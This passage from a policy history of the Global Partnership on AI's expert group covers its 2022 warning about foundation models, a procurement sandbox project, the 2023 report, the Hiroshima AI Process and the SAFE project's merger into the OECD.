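The consultants described one possible effect on policy. GPAI's social media experts had talked to the British Home Office about making recommender systems more transparent, and the consultants wrote that these talks led to a joint declaration by Britain and New Zealand in September 2022. They took this account from a report by GPAI's own experts, so it is not independent evidence of the talks' effect.

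## Foundation models, regulatory sandboxes and the 2023 report

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, just over a week after the Tokyo summit where GPAI's experts presented their first annual report. The experts had already identified the technology behind it as a problem for governments, but their warning was short and did not lead to a recommendation.

### The warning about foundation models

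A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Large language models, which produce text, are the best-known kind. In the 2022 report, GPAI's experts listed "Foundational Models" among the emerging technologies whose effects they wanted to explore, along with privacy-enhancing technologies and a combination of industrial sensors, virtual reality and blockchain.

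The experts found the models' capabilities impressive but called the models "very opaque" and "weakly controllable". In other words, developers cannot fully explain why a model gives a particular answer, or reliably stop it from giving a harmful one. The experts feared that people would use the models for misinformation campaigns and fraud. They also saw a public interest in developing the technology, but companies were doing most of the research because it took so much computing power. Questions of liability and intellectual property were still open.

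The experts concluded that governments needed "nimble and flexible" ways of governing AI, because legislation could take many years. Their example was the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which by their dates took from 2011 to 2018. They wrote that as recently as 2015 the public had thought of AI as a narrow tool for repetitive tasks. By 2022 models could write text and code and produce art that won competitions.

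The example makes lawmaking look somewhat slower than it was. The European Commission formally proposed the GDPR in January 2012, and the EU adopted it in 2016, giving organisations two years to prepare. Lawmakers can also change a bill while they debate it. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and national governments added some before the Act passed in 2024. Those rules, which cover foundation models, began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal.

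None of the report's twelve recommendations mentions foundation models. The closest is recommendation 8, on whether governments should guide companies' use of AI through formal regulation or industry guidelines. Most of the other recommendations come with at least a paragraph of explanation, but this one is a single sentence. If the experts thought legislation was too slow for foundation models, they could have said so here, but they neither favoured one option nor offered criteria for choosing between them.

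### The procurement sandbox

The experts responded to slow legislation with a project on regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a company or public body tests a new product under a regulator's supervision, on a limited scale and for a limited time. The two sides first agree on what to test and how to protect the people involved. The participant then runs the test and shares the results. These should show the participant what it must change to comply with the law, and the regulator where the rules are unclear or do not fit the technology. CIPL (2025), a think tank on data policy, advises regulators to set clear entry and exit criteria and a fixed timetable, and to provide enough money and staff.

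GPAI's *Sandbox for Responsible AI* reported wide interest in using sandboxes for AI but few examples of how to design and run one. The responsible AI group wanted to supply an example for public procurement, which is how governments buy goods and services. In its 2022 report, the group proposed a prototype with a simulation environment and steps for officials to follow. The prototype would define what an audit of an AI product had to cover and explain in simple terms how to evaluate one.

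According to CEIMIA's *Sandbox for responsible AI public procurement*, the experts planned to choose a use of AI in workshops with a government, then build, test and revise a sandbox for it. They would publish a specification, a testing protocol and a template for other governments. For instance, a city buying an AI system to answer questions about housing benefit could try it on invented cases. The city could check whether some groups of residents got worse answers, and whether its purchasing rules required the supplier to provide the right evidence.

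This would have been useful, but it does not follow from the warning about foundation models. The experts described dangers from models that anyone could put to many uses, while a sandbox tests a particular use. A fraudster would not apply to enter a sandbox, and good results from the housing assistant would reveal little about what he could do with the same model. A sandbox would also not give public researchers more computing power.

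A better argument for the project is that governments are large customers, so they could make suppliers document and test the underlying model. A sandbox would show which demands were practical. The experts did not make this argument, but they expected that their work on flexible governance would have to go beyond sandboxes.

The project progressed slowly. According to IndiaAI's *Leveraging AI Potential By Ensuring Adoption of Responsible AI*, its co-lead Aditya Mohan said at the New Delhi summit in December 2023 that the team had spent the year reviewing existing material on AI procurement. He said it would build and test a sandbox with a government in 2024 and publish guidelines in 2025. But the experts' annual report a month earlier had omitted the project from the 2024 work plan. *Working Group on Responsible AI*, the OECD's online archive of the group's reports from 2020 to 2024, lists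 none on sandboxes. The project apparently ended without a tested prototype. Martínez nevertheless counted "elaborated protocols on how to create sandboxes" among the experts' work in her letter for the 2023 report.

### AI sandboxes in EU law

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox in operation by 2 August 2026. Authorities can also set up sandboxes for a region or a sector, including the public sector, or share one with another country.

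Ahern (2025), a law professor, doubted that companies would find regulatory sandboxes attractive. Participation is voluntary, companies may worry about confidentiality, and the regulator cannot relax the law during a test. The Act does protect participants from administrative fines if they follow the regulator's guidance in good faith. But completing a sandbox does not create a legal presumption that a product complies with the Act, while following harmonised technical standards does. Many companies may therefore prefer to follow the standards. Ahern also called on the Commission to issue rules and guidance to keep national sandboxes consistent.

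The EU has funded a project called EUSAiR to support the sandboxes. In 2026 it backed a workshop for researchers, policy specialists and people from industry, according to CybeRights.

The Act keeps sandboxes separate from its rules for general-purpose models, which place duties directly on the models' developers. These rules are closer to what the experts called for in their warning than a procurement sandbox would have been.

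### The Town Hall and the Montreal workshop

After ChatGPT's release, the US government asked Martínez for a quick analysis of how generative AI would add to the existing problems with AI. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and most of it runs on foundation models. In January 2023 Martínez met the support centres and the working groups' co-chairs and proposed a "Town Hall", an online meeting of experts and Members. The Town Hall took place on 15 May.

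In her letter for the 2023 report, which GPAI published that November, Martínez wrote that the experts had been able to react because she had a direct relationship with one of the Members. She was acknowledging that the group had no regular way for a government to ask it an urgent question, and she wanted to create one.

At the Town Hall, the experts argued that scientists and developers outside the big companies needed better access to resources for building AI. The 2022 report had made a similar point about computing power. Members asked which risks existing law did not cover, whether large language models needed broader requirements because people could use them in so many settings, and who should be liable when something went wrong. They also asked about copyright, personal data and how to tell AI-generated content from human work. The 2023 report summarises these questions at length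 but includes almost none of the experts' answers.

The Innovation Workshop in Montreal on 25 and 26 September was meant to produce projects. The organisers first surveyed Members about their priorities. Mixed teams of experts and officials then chose the problems they thought most important, collected possible solutions and presented plans on the second day. One track covered how to govern generative AI and another how to limit its effects. The 80 participants proposed 44 initiatives, mainly on education, awareness, safety, standards and the assessment of AI. They rated the workshop nine out of ten on average.

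Five ideas from the workshop reached the 2024 work plan. The experts proposed to coordinate access to computing power, audit whether AI developers complied with safety codes, create a GPAI Academy to make short educational videos, and build a space for collaboration. The fifth was about using AI against climate change, although the organisers had cancelled the workshop's climate track. The proposed audits came closest to the concerns of 2022, since they would have examined the companies that built the models.

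### The Hiroshima process and the claim of influence

Four days after the Town Hall, G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and started what became the Hiroshima AI Process, a joint effort to deal with generative AI. They wanted GPAI to contribute practical projects. The 2023 report presents this as following from the Town Hall, but governments usually negotiate most of a summit's text in advance, so the order of events is weak evidence that the experts influenced it.

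The experts told a UN forum in Kyoto on 9 October that they had work under way on all of the process's concerns. Later that month the G7 leaders welcomed guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and again called for projects with GPAI. In the New Delhi declaration, GPAI's ministers acknowledged the partnership's contribution to the leaders' statement. This acknowledgement is some evidence of influence, although it comes from GPAI's own Members.

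Martínez wrote in her letter that the experts had presented some of their work to the US Congress and the European Commission, and that some of it had "been incorporated into Executive Orders and AI directives". She did not say which orders, directives or work she meant.

The most plausible candidate is a proposal that GPAI experts made in a July 2023 paper, that companies should release advanced foundation models only with a way of detecting their output. Alistair Knott, who co-led the social media project, repeated the idea in New Delhi. He said that existing detection tools "don't really work" and that each company should have to supply a reliable one for free. The proposal was much more specific than recommendation 8 and dealt directly with misinformation.

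President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 asked officials to study how to label and detect AI-generated content. The final AI Act requires companies to mark such content so that software can recognise it. But the Act was still under negotiation when Martínez wrote her letter, and the idea had many supporters, including leading AI companies that had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would develop watermarks. The OECD's archive also says that the social media project influenced the AI Act and the Hiroshima process, again without giving details. The experts may well have contributed to the debate, but there is no good evidence that a government took a provision from them.

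### What changed in the 2023 report

The 2023 report is less than half as long as the first one and has a different structure. The experts had devised their own four pillars in 2022, but in 2023 they sorted their projects, including some new proposals, under the four priorities that Members had chosen.

| Members' priority | Projects listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Resilient society | 9 | Safety of generative AI, AI for small businesses |
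| Human rights | 7 | Social media, fair work |
| Climate change | 2 | RAISE, AI for small farms |
| Global health | 2 | Pandemic models, privacy-enhancing technologies |

The new arrangement made it easier for governments to find work on subjects they had asked for. It also showed that the experts had covered those subjects unevenly. "Resilient society" was broad enough to include intellectual property and AI literacy for factory workers, while climate change had only two projects, one of which also appeared under resilience. Neither of the two health projects was in the plan for 2024, although the pandemic team still published case studies that November.

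The 2024 plan contained 25 projects, 12 of them new, but five of the 25 were ideas from the Montreal workshop that did not yet have teams. If a Member wanted to adopt one of these ideas, GPAI would use a faster approval procedure and then look for experts to carry it out. The other 20 were more developed, and several of the new ones dealt with generative AI, including its effects on doctors and on jobs in South America.

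The experts' main request was that Members support new projects. They also made five recommendations based on the workshop, three of which were about holding better workshops. They did not write new policy recommendations for governments or review what had happened to the previous twelve. For a government deciding how to regulate foundation models, the second report was therefore less useful than the first, even though generative AI was now its main subject.

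### SAFE and the merger with the OECD

The experts' main project on generative AI was Safety and Assurance of Generative AI, or SAFE. They planned to identify existing safety initiatives and companies, assess how well their solutions worked, and present the solutions to governments. Members approved the project in New Delhi as part of the work plan, but it did not begin until the second half of 2024.

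Japan had offered to host a third support centre, partly in response to the Hiroshima process. On 1 December 2023 the G7's digital ministers welcomed generative AI projects that the planned centre would support, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The centre opened in July 2024 at NICT, a national research institute for communications technology, and made SAFE its core task.

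That same month, GPAI's summit in India agreed on the integrated partnership with the OECD, and SAFE became an OECD project. The Tokyo centre invited about 400 GPAI and OECD experts to apply and selected 18, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *SAFE Project*. Martínez led the work on the technical safety of large language models and on the data used in them. Cyrus Hodes led a third track on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

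The experts first met on 10 October 2024. They worried that policymakers' knowledge was falling behind developments in AI safety, and they wanted closer contact with the AI safety institutes that several governments had set up. According to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on the SAFE Project Plenary Meeting* (2024), Yuko Harayama, who headed the centre, replied that cooperation had begun but that the institutes were coordinating among themselves first. GPAI was by then one of several bodies working on AI safety.

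SAFE finished its work at the end of 2024, after seven working group meetings. It produced a searchable database of risks and ways to reduce them, along with two reports, one on technical trustworthiness and data governance and the other mapping AI safety risks and solutions around the world. The reports came out in September 2025, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Publication of the SAFE Project Report* (2025). The project had completed its first step, identifying what existed, but the Tokyo centre does not mention in its account of SAFE any government that had put a solution into practice.

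The reports appeared more than two and a half years after the United States had asked for a quick analysis. The Town Hall had been a faster response, but the delay was a poor result for experts who had criticised the slowness of legislation. The experts did the work in about three months. Most of the delay came before they started, while GPAI set up the Tokyo centre and joined the OECD, and after they finished, when the reports needed approval within the OECD and GPAI.

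The merger introduced the need for approval. Until then, the experts had published their own opinions under a disclaimer. The remaining reports from the 2024 plan still came out that way, with a note that GPAI and OECD members had not approved them. Approval may give later reports more weight with governments, but it also lets governments object to what the experts write.

The expert group's members joined a larger pool with the OECD's experts, and the group's 2023 annual report was apparently its last. The responsible AI group also reported on its work every year from 2020 to 2023, but the archive contains only project reports for 2024. GPAI still held plenaries, but the word no longer meant the experts' meeting at a summit, since one took place in November 2024, before the December summit in Belgrade.

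The Innovation Workshop continued after the annual report ended. France hosted it in 2024 and Japan in May 2025. More than 170 people from 41 countries took part in the 2025 workshop, and 44% of them came from government agencies, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025). Sandboxes came up again when one group proposed using international ones to test technical standards and contract terms that would make it easier to share data across borders. The organisers took the workshop's proposals to a GPAI plenary that June.
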